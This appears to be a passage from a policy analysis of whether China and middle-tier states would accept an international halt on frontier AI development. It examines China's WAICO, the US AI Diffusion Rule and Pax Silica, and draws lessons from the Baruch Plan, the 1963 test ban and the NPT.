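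The benefits China has announced so far are modest. In Shanghai, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training programmes and seminars over five years. By comparison, he told the BRICS leaders that China's wider Global Development Initiative had trained more than 200,000 people in its first five years. He also promised centres for AI applications with six regional groups, including the African Union and the Arab League, and said that 30 countries would get to use MAZU, a Chinese weather-warning system that uses AI. China could have made these pledges without WAICO and could withdraw them without a vote there.

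WAICO does not closely resemble the exclusive groups that China condemns. Ma said that any willing government could join, and its published aims do not include denying technology to outsiders. Its American counterpart, Pax Silica, is closer to a supply club. Washington launched it in December 2025 to secure supply chains for AI and semiconductors, and its signatories include Australia, Japan, India and Britain. *Lianhe Zaobao*, a Singaporean newspaper, contrasts the two initiatives.

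WAICO is harder to reconcile with China's demand for UN leadership. The financial news outlet Caixin describes it as an attempt to shape global governance outside the UN system, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, doesn't seem to have objected. KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that he attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative. But he added that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". Although WAICO has 29 founding members, most governments, including that of the United States, remain outside it.

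### Losing control, and whether Beijing could accept a halt

China's programme also covers the danger that most worries halt advocates, loss of control over the technology. The risk had appeared in several official documents before Premier Li Qiang warned of it in June. Zeng and colleagues write that China's 2023 initiative, its AI Safety Governance Framework of 2024 (revised in 2025) and the Action Plan offer guidelines meant to address "the risks of technological loss of control". In Shanghai, Xi said people must ensure AI is "always under human control", and called for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems.

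Zeng and colleagues go further in their own report for the World Internet Conference, a Chinese-led body. The report's contributors came from Chinese companies and universities, and one co-leader was from Cambridge, so it is close to official thinking but not official. Zeng and colleagues argue that AI risks cross borders, that rules made by one country or region cannot easily contain them, and that no nation can expect to escape the effects. MIRI argues for a halt on much the same grounds, but they conclude that the world needs a governance framework centred on the UN.

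Whether China's position rules out a halt depends on which part of it one emphasises. China objects to exclusive groups that obstruct other countries. A halt that bound its founders as tightly as anyone else, and that any state could join, would not obviously be such a group. The principle of equal rights is harder to satisfy. Governments could hold an equal right to develop AI and agree to exercise it only up to a common limit, as they do with fishing quotas. But China could reply that a common limit is not equal when American firms are already past it.

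Xi's promise to keep AI under human control could count in favour of a halt. If China's own scientists came to believe that nobody could control a superhuman system, keeping that promise would mean not building one. The dispute would then be about the evidence, and China would have no reason based on its principles to refuse a halt.

There are stronger signs that Beijing doesn't want to stop. Xi told the Shanghai conference that China was improving its laws so that the "fine steed of AI gallops with both speed and stability". The safety measures he listed are ones a government takes while development continues. He also put AI at the centre of China's plans for new industries, and a halt would deprive those industries of better general models. Advocates would have to justify a halt on security grounds, so he could accuse them of overstretching the concept of security. That charge is vague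 enough to use against any limit he disliked.

The texts therefore leave room for a halt that China helped to write, but they contain no sign that it wants to write one. They would seriously hamper a halt designed in Washington or by a club of democracies. A joint American and Chinese draft like MIRI's would address China's complaint that it lacks a say, but it would contradict Xi's statement that all countries must write the rules. Xi would have to either explain to the BRICS leaders why two powers could do what he had told them no power should do, or bring the draft to the UN, where an agreement would take longer and more governments would want something in return.

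### Does China keep to its own principles?

China's record on openness is mixed. On the weekend of the BRICS summit, Stan (2026) reported in *Xi pitches open-source AI to BRICS as Beijing weighs curbs* that Beijing was considering limits on its own models. According to the Business Times, a social media account often used to signal official policy said China should restrict access to the most powerful features of AI models. That statement is not a rule, and there may be good safety reasons for such a limit. But American companies also give safety reasons for keeping their models closed, and Chen counts closed ecosystems among the ways certain countries worsen the imbalance in AI.

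A Chinese limit would matter most to the countries that Xi is courting. They could keep the open-weight models they had already downloaded, but Beijing could withhold the next ones. That would leave them roughly where a halt would, without their having joined any treaty. China has not defined its limit, whereas the European Union has rules that developers in other countries, such as Brazil, can look up. According to ETV Bharat, EU law exempts open-source models from some duties unless they pose a systemic risk, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to restrict such risky models' access to the market or fine their makers.

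China also has its own leverage over supply chains, through rare earths. It can fairly say that it is responding to earlier American controls, and a state under pressure may keep a weapon it would rather see abolished. But this defence makes China's objection to cutting off supplies depend on what others do, which is a weaker principle than the one Xi put to the BRICS leaders.

China, as the country in second place, also stands to gain from nearly everything it proposes. Open models make it harder for the leader to charge a high price for closed ones, an end to chip controls would help China catch up, and letting all countries write the rules would keep the leader from writing them alone. Beijing made a similar complaint about the 1963 nuclear test ban, before it had a bomb. China's self-interest doesn't make its argument wrong, since the country a rule holds back is usually the first to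 notice. But it is unclear whether China would keep the same principles if it took the lead. Fortune (2026) reports that some technology analysts already see China as an innovator, no longer just catching up. If Beijing does restrict its best models as they approach the frontier, its commitment to openness will look much more like a follower's strategy.

Song Yang, an economist at Renmin University, told Global Times (*China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation at WAIC*, 2026) that Xi's approach would share the gains from AI with countries worldwide, especially developing ones. The modest number of training places suggests that China is still far from keeping that promise.

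Zeng and colleagues argue that export controls have not effectively stopped AI from spreading, may undermine the advantage of the countries that impose them, and make others less willing to cooperate on safety. For the second point they cite an article from the Brookings Institution, an American research group, so it isn't only a Chinese complaint. But if the controls have failed, they can't have kept China behind, which weakens the charge that Washington is locking in its lead. The point about cooperation holds either way, because a government can resent even a failed attempt to hold it back.

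Peng Nian, who directs a research centre on Asia in Hong Kong, is more candid. He told *Lianhe Zaobao* that both Washington and Beijing are trying to build circles of friends in AI, and that the one with more partners and more widely accepted standards will hold the initiative. He said China is "clearly" doing this and called it a necessary step. He sees no conflict between that ambition and the interests of smaller states, which are drawn to China because it has capital and is willing to provide public goods.

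His account contains a better argument for the programme than Song's, because it doesn't depend on China being generous. While two powers compete for partners, each has a reason to offer smaller countries cheap models, training and a seat in its organisation. If the two agreed on a halt, they might compete less for support. The weather warnings and training courses would remain legal, but countries such as Indonesia or Brazil would have less bargaining power when they asked for anything more.

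## American chip controls as seen from the countries in the middle tier

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which sorted every country into three tiers and limited how many advanced AI chips most of them could buy. The rule gave Indonesia and Brazil an early indication of how little bargaining power they might have. The Trump administration dropped it in May, just before companies had to comply, but it is still the closest thing to a worldwide system of access to AI that non-leading states have faced.

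The rule let American companies keep training models of any size, so it was not a halt and can't show how other states would respond to leaders who had also bound themselves. But it helps explain why a government in New Delhi or Brasília might distrust the next limits from Washington.

### Three tiers and a cap

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, wrote the rule. Its earlier controls on AI chips were aimed mainly at China. The new rule required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, and BIS decided whether to grant one largely based on the buyer's tier, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025).

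| Tier | Who was in it | Advanced AI chips | Parameters of the largest closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | The United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan | Approval likely; many buyers exempt from the licence | Exempt from the licence if the buyer met security rules |
| Middle | Everyone else, including India, Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates | Approval likely up to a national cap, then refusal | Refusal likely |
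| Third | China, Russia and 20 other countries, plus Macau | Refusal likely | Refusal likely |

The middle tier included Israel, Singapore and 17 of the 27 EU members, as well as countries in the Global South. Poland and Portugal, both NATO allies, had the same status as Nigeria.

BIS set the cap at 790 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed, according to AGORA's copy of the rule, *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). Perkins Coie puts that at roughly 50,000 high-end AI chips. Every country in the tier had this same total for the three years to 2027, so India, with some 1.4 billion people, had the same limit as Fiji.

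A government could double its country's cap by giving the American government certain assurances. A single buyer could also import about 1,700 chips a year beyond the cap without a licence.

The biggest exception to the country caps was for authorised companies, whose chips did not count against the host country's cap, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). A company based in a first-tier country could apply for an authorisation to build data centres across the middle tier, as long as it put no more than a quarter of its AI computing power there and no more than 7 percent in any one country. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. Middle-tier companies could apply too, but for one country at a time and with a ceiling in each.

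A middle-tier country could therefore have ended up with far more than 50,000 chips, but only if companies that BIS had vetted owned the rest. American cloud companies had the easiest route to approval. This would have bothered a government that wanted to rely less on American companies, but perhaps not one that only needed computing power.

### Control over models

The rule also covered the trained parameters of closed models that had taken more than 10²⁶ operations to train, about twice as many as any developer had used at the time. BIS exempted open-weight models and closed models no more capable than the best open one. It would normally refuse to let companies based outside the first tier obtain the parameters of the remaining models.

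This control also applied to models trained abroad on American chips. If a Brazilian company had trained such a model in Brazil on Nvidia chips and kept it closed, it would have needed a licence from Washington to send the model to another country, or even to another company in Brazil. First-tier buyers who used the licence exemption for chips also had to promise not to rent the chips to companies from outside the tier for training models of this size, unless BIS agreed.

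The cap on chips was loose enough for a middle-tier country to reach the frontier of the day. If each of 50,000 chips did about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, around 40 percent of an H100's peak, together they would reach 10²⁶ operations in about two months. In practice no country would have had all its chips in one cluster, and the frontier would have moved on. But the same chips would reach the 10²⁴-operation limit in MIRI's draft treaty in about 14 hours.

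On training alone, a halt at MIRI's line would be far stricter with India or Brazil than the Diffusion Rule was, but it would put the same limit on the United States. That would be an improvement for a government that disliked the rule because it was unequal, but worse for one that mainly wanted to build its own models.

### Why the rule looks like the cartel charge come true

American officials were largely open about wanting to stay ahead. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a fact sheet published with the rule, called it essential that "the world's AI runs on American rails", a phrase that strongly supports the critics' case.

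There was also a security case for the rule. According to the fact sheet, hostile countries use AI, including American-made AI, for mass surveillance and other abuses, and BIS worried about weapons and cyberattacks. It is reasonable to want the largest clusters of chips in places where they are hard to steal from or divert. That supports the rule's security standards for data centres, but it is a poor argument for giving Portugal the same cap as countries with far weaker ties to Washington.

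The rule was unequal by design, and the countries under the cap had no vote on it. BIS invited public comments, but planned to review the caps each year with the American departments of State, Energy and Defense. Cai and Guan (2026) describe this as a general problem in *The Differentiated Global South*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai. They write that developing countries have the most influence in bodies like the UN General Assembly, whose resolutions are not binding, and the least over binding measures such as export controls.

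All three claims in the cartel charge were therefore true of the Diffusion Rule, at least as intended. They don't automatically apply to a halt, because the rule protected the American lead by letting the United States carry on developing AI, which a halt would forbid. But a government that had just read about American rails might well suspect that a halt was the same policy with a more persuasive justification.

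### After the caps

In May 2025 BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, told its officials not to enforce it and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The Trump administration then began selling American AI abroad instead of rationing it.

In July 2025 Trump ordered a programme to promote AI exports, and the Commerce Department launched it that October. Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program* says it aims to advance American leadership and make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries. The programme promotes "full-stack" packages, which bundle the hardware and software a customer needs to run AI. DLA Piper's *Department of Commerce seeks AI technology packages for export promotion* (2026) says that groups of companies were to assemble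 the packages and submit them to the government. The official notice in the Federal Register (2026) gave them from April to the end of June 2026 to apply.

For a country that had been facing a cap, this is an improvement. But American officials choose which packages to promote, so the country takes part as a customer. Trump's officials also hope to keep the world using American technology, as Biden's did, but by increasing supply rather than limiting it.

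Washington also made deals with individual governments. In October 2025 Trump signed trade agreements with Malaysia, Thailand, Vietnam and Cambodia that included terms on the critical minerals used in chips and data centres, according to Mondaq's *White House Pursues Multilateral Approach to AI Leadership Amid Trade Negotiations*. Nine months earlier, BIS had put Cambodia in the bottom tier with China and Russia. Malaysia can bargain with its rare earths, estimated at 16.1 million tons. A country with no minerals and a small market would presumably get less from individual deals than from a rule that treated every country in its tier alike.

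The largest successor is Pax Silica, Washington's supply-chain group. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), from the American think tank ITIF, lists the founders as the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. The Diffusion Rule had originally put Singapore and Israel in the middle tier. India signed during the AI summit it hosted in February 2026, according to ANI's *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency* (2026). The European Commission signed for the whole EU on 25 June, according to its *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). That brought in the 17 EU members that BIS had left out of its first tier. The National (2026) counted 24 member countries that month, and ITIF counted 25 signatories by August.

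ITIF describes the founding declaration as a framework for strengthening supply chains and coordinating economic security, not as a promise of chips. Still, countries that Washington had placed in the middle tier in 2025 were willing to join an American-led group a year later.

That won't necessarily help anyone who wants a halt. By August, 35 countries had also signed a separate AI Opportunity Statement, which promotes AI access and development. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026), which appears to describe the same text, says the signatories commit to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. A halt would be among the strictest forms of regulation. Pax Silica includes many of the countries that a halt coalition would need, but Washington has gathered them for nearly the opposite purpose.

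### What non-leading states ask for

The AI Impact Summit in New Delhi was the fourth in a series of global summits that began at Bletchley Park in Britain, and the first in the Global South (Nolan, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, 2026). *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026) lists 89 endorsers: 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund. *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, on the Indian information portal Vikaspedia, gives a total of 91.

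The endorsers want AI resources to be cheaper and easier to get, so that all countries can "develop, adopt and deploy AI for the benefit of their citizens". A halt would mainly restrict development.

The declaration sets no limits on frontier AI, and on security it mentions "industry-led voluntary measures". Its main answer to unequal access is a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI. Unlike the American diffusion rule, the charter is voluntary and non-binding, and the declaration's endorsers only "take note" of it.

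The declaration is good evidence that governments want more access, but poor evidence of how angry they are about American controls. The United States, China, Russia and Iran all endorsed it, and at least one of them would have rejected a text that condemned chip controls.

Cai and Guan describe similar requests in other statements from developing countries. In its AI strategy, the African Union links AI to education, health and agriculture, and calls for data and models suited to African languages. When Brazil chaired the G20 in 2024, it tied AI to sustainable development and to digital public infrastructure, such as national identity and payment systems. That year, the G20's digital ministers called for stronger technological capacity in developing countries. BRICS leaders, meeting in Kazan, encouraged members to exchange policies and build capacity through a study group. According to Cai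 and Guan, most of this cooperation has not gone beyond declarations and working groups.

Some governments that make these requests object to anyone restricting the technology, while others mainly object to being restricted themselves. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether promotion to the first tier would have satisfied them.

For India, it might have. At one summit it called for access for all countries and joined a group whose American sponsor restricts chip exports to China. When India signed, Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state, said "we say no to weaponised dependency", a line that a critic of the Diffusion Rule could have used against the United States. India has also sought membership of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the club of states that controls nuclear exports. This isn't hypocritical, because a country can think a club unfair and still prefer to be in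 it.

China objects to the restrictions themselves, though nobody has offered it a way to gain access. Brazil and Indonesia are harder to classify. Both have joined WAICO, but it doesn't require members to give up American suppliers. Cai and Guan find that most developing countries combine data laws modelled on Europe's with American cloud services and Chinese infrastructure.

The founders of a halt could probably win over a country that wanted entry by making it a founder too. That country would then have less reason to complain on behalf of those still outside, and might even come to prefer a small membership. A country that objected to tiers on principle would still want them abolished, even if it were offered a place.

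### Who would lose most from a halt

Cai and Guan argue that the Global South is unlikely to form a single bloc on AI, because its members differ too much in what they can do and what they want. Their research centre is close to China's AI diplomacy, and their praise for Beijing's initiatives may reflect that. However, they rely largely on outside data, such as the Oxford Insights index of how ready governments are for AI, to sort about 22 countries and regions into four types, which they present as patterns that a country can move between.

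The "sovereignty-shaping" states have money, large markets or diplomatic weight, and want their own rules and computing power. India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and the UAE are the main examples. These states would lose most from a halt, at least in technology they might otherwise have built. India's national AI programme has a budget of about $1.25 billion and has deployed more than 38,000 AI chips. That is about three-quarters of the Diffusion Rule's national cap, though chips that arrived before 2025 would not have counted toward it. Brazil plans to spend about 23 billion reais, and Egypt wants a national language model in Arabic.

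Cai and Guan think these countries want enough capability of their own to bargain with foreign suppliers, rather than to catch up with the frontier soon. That makes the loss smaller but doesn't remove it, because a limit of 10²⁴ operations is low enough to restrict a serious national model, and a supplier has less reason to offer good terms to a customer who has promised never to build a rival.

The Gulf states would have a different problem, because they have put their capital and energy into becoming regional centres for computing. Running existing models would still take a lot of chips, but a halt would end demand for ever larger training runs. Malaysia could have the same problem, since it has approved about $22 billion of digital investment, mostly aimed at AI and data centres. Cai and Guan put it in a more cautious "rule-balancing" group with most of its neighbours in Southeast Asia.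 Singapore might do better, because it doesn't train frontier models and already supplies tools for testing AI, which inspectors would need during a halt.

Most African countries are in the "development-first" group, and neither the cap nor a halt would stop much that they could do today. Rwanda has about three data centres and Nigeria about 28. Their governments care more about farming, health and schools than about frontier models, and permitted AI tools could do much of that work. The last group, which includes many Pacific and Caribbean states, depends on outsiders for technology, money and often rules.

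A halt would still deprive these poorer countries of better open-weight models. Cai and Guan warn against expecting too much from such models, since a country needs chips and skilled staff to run them. But if the next generation could give sound medical advice cheaply, a country that never planned to train a model but has few doctors might lose more from a halt than India would.

Poorer countries may also have others speaking for them. India and Brazil regularly raise developing countries' concerns at the G20 and BRICS, but Cai and Guan point out that they are also pursuing their own industrial advantage and do not necessarily represent the South's collective interests. If India opposed a halt in the name of the developing world, it would also be defending its own AI programme. Kenya might care more about getting affordable computing power.

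## The Baruch Plan and the 1963 test ban: the charge when others were catching up

Governments made the cartel charge about nuclear weapons long before anyone made it about AI. The Soviet Union made it in 1946 against an American plan to put atomic energy under international control, and China did so in 1963 against a treaty that banned most nuclear tests. Both countries were developing a bomb at the time and refused to stop. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949 and China in 1964.

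Some campaigners for an AI treaty take the American plan as their model. Rufo Guerreschi, who wants Washington and Beijing to lead a global treaty, named his Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI after it, though he says he wants to learn from its mistakes. The original plan's most contentious feature was the order in which each side would make concessions.

### Control first, bombs last

In June 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. On 14 June its delegate, Bernard Baruch, presented a plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he proposed an international authority that would own or manage every atomic activity dangerous to world security, starting with uranium and thorium. It would license and inspect the rest. Only the authority could do research on atomic explosives. It would also promote peaceful uses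 and spread its plants and stockpiles around the world so that no one country held them all.

Baruch offered to end the American monopoly, but only as the last step. Governments would first have to agree on a system of control, get it working and set up punishments for violators. Then the manufacture of bombs would stop, the United States would dispose of those it had, and the authority would receive full information on how to produce atomic energy. He wanted the authority's charter to fix the stages in advance, or at least the way to move from one to the next, but he gave no dates. Until states ratified the treaty, Washington would disclose only what they needed to understand its proposals.

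The Baruch Plan would eventually have applied the same rules to every country, but the Soviet Union would have taken most of the risk before then. In the early stages, it would have had to stop work on its own bomb and let foreigners survey its uranium and inspect its plants, while the United States kept its bombs. If the agreement had then collapsed, the United States would still have had a working weapon, and the Soviet Union would have lost time and shown its rival where its uranium was. Even if every stage had gone to plan, American scientists would still have known how to build a bomb, which Soviet scientists had never done. Baruch thought another country might need several years to make one from scratch.

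Baruch also wanted to remove the veto over punishment. Under the UN Charter, the Security Council could punish a state only if all five great powers agreed, so any of them could block its own punishment. He argued that there would be no time for long debates, because a government that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months.

The United States would have lost its veto too, so the rule was formally equal. But Nuremberg Media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021), which retells the dispute from the Russian side, points out that the authority would have decided by majority vote, and that "the majority clearly belonged to the United States". The United States could therefore give up its veto with little risk, while the Soviet Union needed its own for protection.

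Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June with a draft that reversed the order of the Baruch Plan, the *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (United Nations, 1946). Walter Bedell Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, reported that it would ban the production and use of atomic weapons and "provide for destruction of existing stores". Gromyko wanted each state to punish violators within its own borders, according to the press report *Soviet's Proposal* (Papers Past, July 1946). He also insisted on keeping the veto "in any circumstances", according to *Russian Views on Atomic Energy* (1946) in the New Zealand newspaper *Press*.

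Gromyko's plan put the early risk on the Americans. They would have destroyed their bombs without knowing whether the Soviet Union was secretly building some, and only Soviet authorities could have punished a Soviet violator. The Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, answered Gromyko with a list of earlier bans that had failed, including one on poisoning wells. Washington also had a military reason not to give up its atomic deterrent without adequate controls, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, because its conventional forces were shrinking fast while Soviet troops seemed to threaten eastern Europe.

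Some weaker states did not share the Soviet suspicion. The *Press* reported that the delegates of Mexico and China, which the Nationalists still governed, praised the American plan and wanted the veto removed. But Soviet agreement mattered most, and Gromyko rejected the plan outright on 24 July. The Soviet Union abstained when the commission voted on 31 December, and the plan had failed by early 1947.

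### Whether either side wanted agreement

Scholars disagree about how close the two sides came to an agreement. In one of two studies that Hatz reviews, Zaidi and Dafoe describe the years after the war as a rare period when great powers seriously discussed avoiding an arms race and influential people considered giving up the American monopoly. They blame the failure on the emerging Cold War, worries about sovereignty, too much secrecy and domestic politics. In the other, Boudreaux and colleagues put more weight on the cartel charge and conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as an attempt to cement American dominance.

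Others doubt that there was much to negotiate. Atomic Archive calls the talks "a debate in name only", because neither side conceded anything in the six months after Baruch's speech. The Wilson Center's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, indicates that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, paid careful attention to their position at the UN but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable.

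If Stalin meant to have a bomb whatever the terms, a fairer order of steps would not have won him over. Moscow did move a little. *The USSR Proposes Disarmament* (Potyarkin and Kortunov, 1986), an official Soviet collection, lists Soviet proposals on atomic controls from June 1947. A US government chronology published by ICAAD records that in January 1952 the Soviet Union proposed that the ban and the controls take effect at the same time, though it still wanted to limit how far the control body could interfere. By then it had its own bombs, so it had less to fear from the early stages. Its continued resistance to intrusive inspection suggests that the order of steps was never the only obstacle.

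The Soviet complaint about the Baruch Plan was sound even if Stalin made it in bad faith. Boudreaux and colleagues draw the lesson that rivals are unlikely to see an AI proposal as fair if it locks in one nation's technological advantage.

### China's statement of July 1963

By 1963 the Soviet Union, which had been catching up at the time of the Baruch Plan, was one of the leading nuclear powers. That summer it agreed with the United States and Britain on the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground. The three countries signed it on 5 August. China, a little over a year from its own first test, had already denounced the treaty in a government statement on 31 July.

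Taiwan Review's *News from the Mainland* (1963), published by Beijing's enemies in Taipei, quotes the statement. China accused the three powers of trying to "consolidate their nuclear monopoly" and bind the hands of the countries they threatened. It argued that because the treaty covered tests but not the weapons themselves, it made it legal for the three to keep making, stockpiling and using them. China called the treaty a "dirty fraud" and refused to join it.

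A week later Wang, China's envoy in Warsaw, repeated the accusation to the American ambassador, John Cabot. Cabot reported the conversation in *Telegram From the Embassy in Poland to the Department of State* (1963). Wang asked how a few nuclear powers could decide human destiny by themselves, and said nobody could settle a major international question without China. He also resented a speech in which President Kennedy had warned of nuclear weapons in the hands of countries "stable and unstable, responsible and irresponsible", because he thought Kennedy was talking like the world's overlord.

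China offered an alternative. On 2 August Premier Zhou Enlai sent it to heads of government in a letter, which Peking Review (1963) printed in full. Every country, nuclear or not, would promise to stop making, testing and stockpiling nuclear weapons and to destroy all that existed. They would begin with four measures:

- close all military bases on foreign soil and bring home any nuclear weapons kept abroad;
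- create nuclear-free zones, including one in Asia and the Pacific that would cover the United States, the Soviet Union, China and Japan;
- end all trade in nuclear weapons and in the technical data for making them;
- stop all tests, including those underground.

A summit of all the world's heads of government would discuss the plan.

On paper, the proposal would have bound China as tightly as anyone, since a ban on all tests would have prevented its first. But most of the burden would have fallen on others. China had no nuclear weapons to destroy. It also said that Moscow had refused in 1959 to give it a sample bomb or nuclear information, as Papers Past records, so it had little to lose from a ban on such transfers. Beijing could be fairly sure that nobody would accept its proposal, which contained no system of inspection. Cabot told Wang that general disarmament was impossible without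 verification, and defended the treaty as a first step.

### How much of the charge was true

Washington denied that it was working with Moscow to keep China from getting the bomb, and a State Department spokesman called the charge propaganda, according to Papers Past's *U.S. Rejects China's Collusion Charge*. American documents from the time suggest that this denial was too simple. Averell Harriman, who was negotiating with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, cabled home that Khrushchev's "first preoccupation is his battle with ChiComs", meaning the Chinese Communists. The cable, in the State Department's *Editorial Note*, refers mainly to the contest for leadership of world communism. But Kennedy told reporters on 1 August that a nuclear-armed China under a Stalinist government could create the most dangerous situation since the Second World War. Washington and Moscow both plainly wanted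 to hold China back, though that doesn't prove they designed the treaty to do it.

The treaty's effects are easier to judge. In September 1963, Zhou complained that the United States had carried out three underground tests since signing, according to a text published by the Wilson Center. The Soviet government had already answered such complaints by saying that American hands "were not bound in this respect before the signing", and that Soviet hands weren't bound either. That was true, but in saying so the Soviet government conceded China's point that the founders had kept the kind of testing they needed. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, concludes that the treaty helped the superpowers develop nuclear arms by making underground tests routine. Underground tests also take more skill and money than open-air tests, so the restriction would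 have been harder on a country new to testing.

However, the founders could not impose that restriction on China, because the treaty bound only the states that joined it. China stayed out and went on developing nuclear weapons. A country in its position would find it much harder to refuse an AI halt that used sanctions or force against outsiders.

Other countries were more willing to accept the treaty. Cabot could already point to wide support for it in early August, and India, which had no bomb, signed. Sinha (1964), writing for India's foreign ministry, described China's arguments as "propagandist" in the title of *Brief Analysis of the propagandist statements on disarmament and nuclear-free zone*. A government with no weapons programme gave up very little by signing and could expect less radioactive fallout. China, which protested most loudly, was nearly ready to test a bomb.

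### From the first test to the last

China exploded its first bomb on 16 October 1964. In a statement that day, published by the Wilson Center (1964), it said the American nuclear threat had forced it to act, and that it would not have needed the bomb if other countries had agreed to a complete ban. China also promised never to use nuclear weapons first, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Chinese Government Statement on the Complete Prohibition and Total Destruction*.

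China then took nearly three decades to join the main nuclear treaty, the nonproliferation treaty, which it acceded to in 1992 as one of the five states allowed to keep nuclear weapons. It held its last test on 29 July 1996 and suspended testing the next day. Negotiators finished the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, which also forbids underground tests, on 22 August. China signed it on 24 September, the day it opened for signature, right after the United States, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs. In 1963 China had asked for an end to underground testing, but by the time it signed, it no longer needed the tests.

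China's conduct in 1996 is the best evidence that it accepted limits only after it had the nuclear capability they restricted. It kept testing until the last weeks of the talks. Our China Story's *Chinese government suspended nuclear testing* summarises the announcement, in which China said that more than 30 years of effort had given it an effective nuclear self-defence force. A government whose main objection was to testing itself would have stopped earlier. China also signed the comprehensive ban without ratifying it, which would have been a stronger commitment. The National Security Archive noted 40 years after the 1963 treaty that the United States and other major powers had still not ratified the ban either.

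The same explanation works less well for China's decision to join the nonproliferation treaty in 1992. China already had the bomb when the treaty opened for signature in 1968 and could have joined on the same privileged terms then. If having the bomb had been enough, it would not have waited 24 years. By 1992 the Soviet Union, a hostile neighbour for much of that time, had just collapsed, and China was trying to repair its foreign relations after the Tiananmen killings of 1989. France, the other nuclear power outside the treaty, also joined that year. In 1996 Beijing gave a diplomatic reason alongside the military one, saying it was responding to the demands of many non-nuclear countries. Having the bomb probably made China willing to consider the limits, and the other changes help explain the timing.

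Like China, the Soviet Union changed its position, first resisting Baruch's controls and later helping write the 1963 treaty. The three countries that wrote the treaty gave up open-air tests only after they had learned to test underground. India moved in the other direction, accepting the partial ban in 1963 but voting against the comprehensive one in 1996. Only Bhutan and Libya voted with it. India tested nuclear weapons two years later.

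If AI followed the same course, China might accept a halt once its models matched the American ones, and the next country behind might then object. Advocates of a halt could not just wait for China to catch up, because the race would meanwhile continue towards the systems they want to prevent. Boudreaux and colleagues think the nonproliferation treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other. They doubt that the major powers will reach a similar agreement on AI until those powers share an understanding of what would keep AI competition stable.

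### When the technology may endanger its owner

A country can keep a nuclear bomb in storage for decades and benefit from other countries' fear of it. If the advocates of a halt are right, a superhuman AI would be dangerous to the country that built it, even if that country had no enemies. A government that believed this would have no reason to insist on building one too, because catching up would only bring the danger closer.

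The Soviet government publicly made a similar argument to China in August 1963. According to an American analysis in the National Security Archive, it said that two or three bombs would not solve China's problems and would make it less secure, because its enemies would aim more bombs at it. China was not persuaded. The warning was easy to dismiss as self-serving because it came from a country that had a large arsenal and had just signed a treaty to limit tests. China can dismiss American warnings about AI in the same way. But Chinese scientists can investigate for themselves whether anyone could control a more capable system, and their government would have less reason to distrust their answer.

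Agreement about the danger might not remove the desire to catch up, because the published proposals would set their limits below the best models that already exist. Beijing could accept that a superhuman system would be a disaster and still want to reach the present American level before it stopped. That desire would probably weaken only once a country had passed today's frontier. A country that was behind would also have a stronger complaint than Gromyko had in one respect, because Baruch promised that the United States would eventually give up its bombs, whereas the founders of a halt would keep their existing models.

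## The nonproliferation treaty and the nuclear suppliers' club

The Baruch Plan would have ended with no country owning the bomb, but the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which opened for signature on 1 July 1968, set no date for that. It let five countries keep their weapons, while every other country that joined promised never to get any. China, one of the five, did not join until 1992. India still refuses to join, and its diplomats developed the most complete case against the treaty. Nearly every other country has joined, but many of them complain that the five have not done what they promised in return.

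### What each class of state promised

Article IX decides which class a country belongs to. The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN disarmament office (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The article names no country, but only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China met that definition. A later explosion cannot change a country's class, so India, which set off its first device in 1974, is not a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty.

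| Article | The five nuclear-weapon states | Every other member |
|---|---|---|
| I and II | Must not give nuclear weapons to anyone, or help a state without them to make them | Must not make, receive or seek help in making nuclear weapons |
| III | No duty to accept inspections | Must accept inspections of all peaceful nuclear activities |
| IV | May use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and must help others if able | The same |
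| VI | Must negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament | The same |

The treaty does not stop the five nuclear-weapon states from building more or better weapons, or from helping one another do so.

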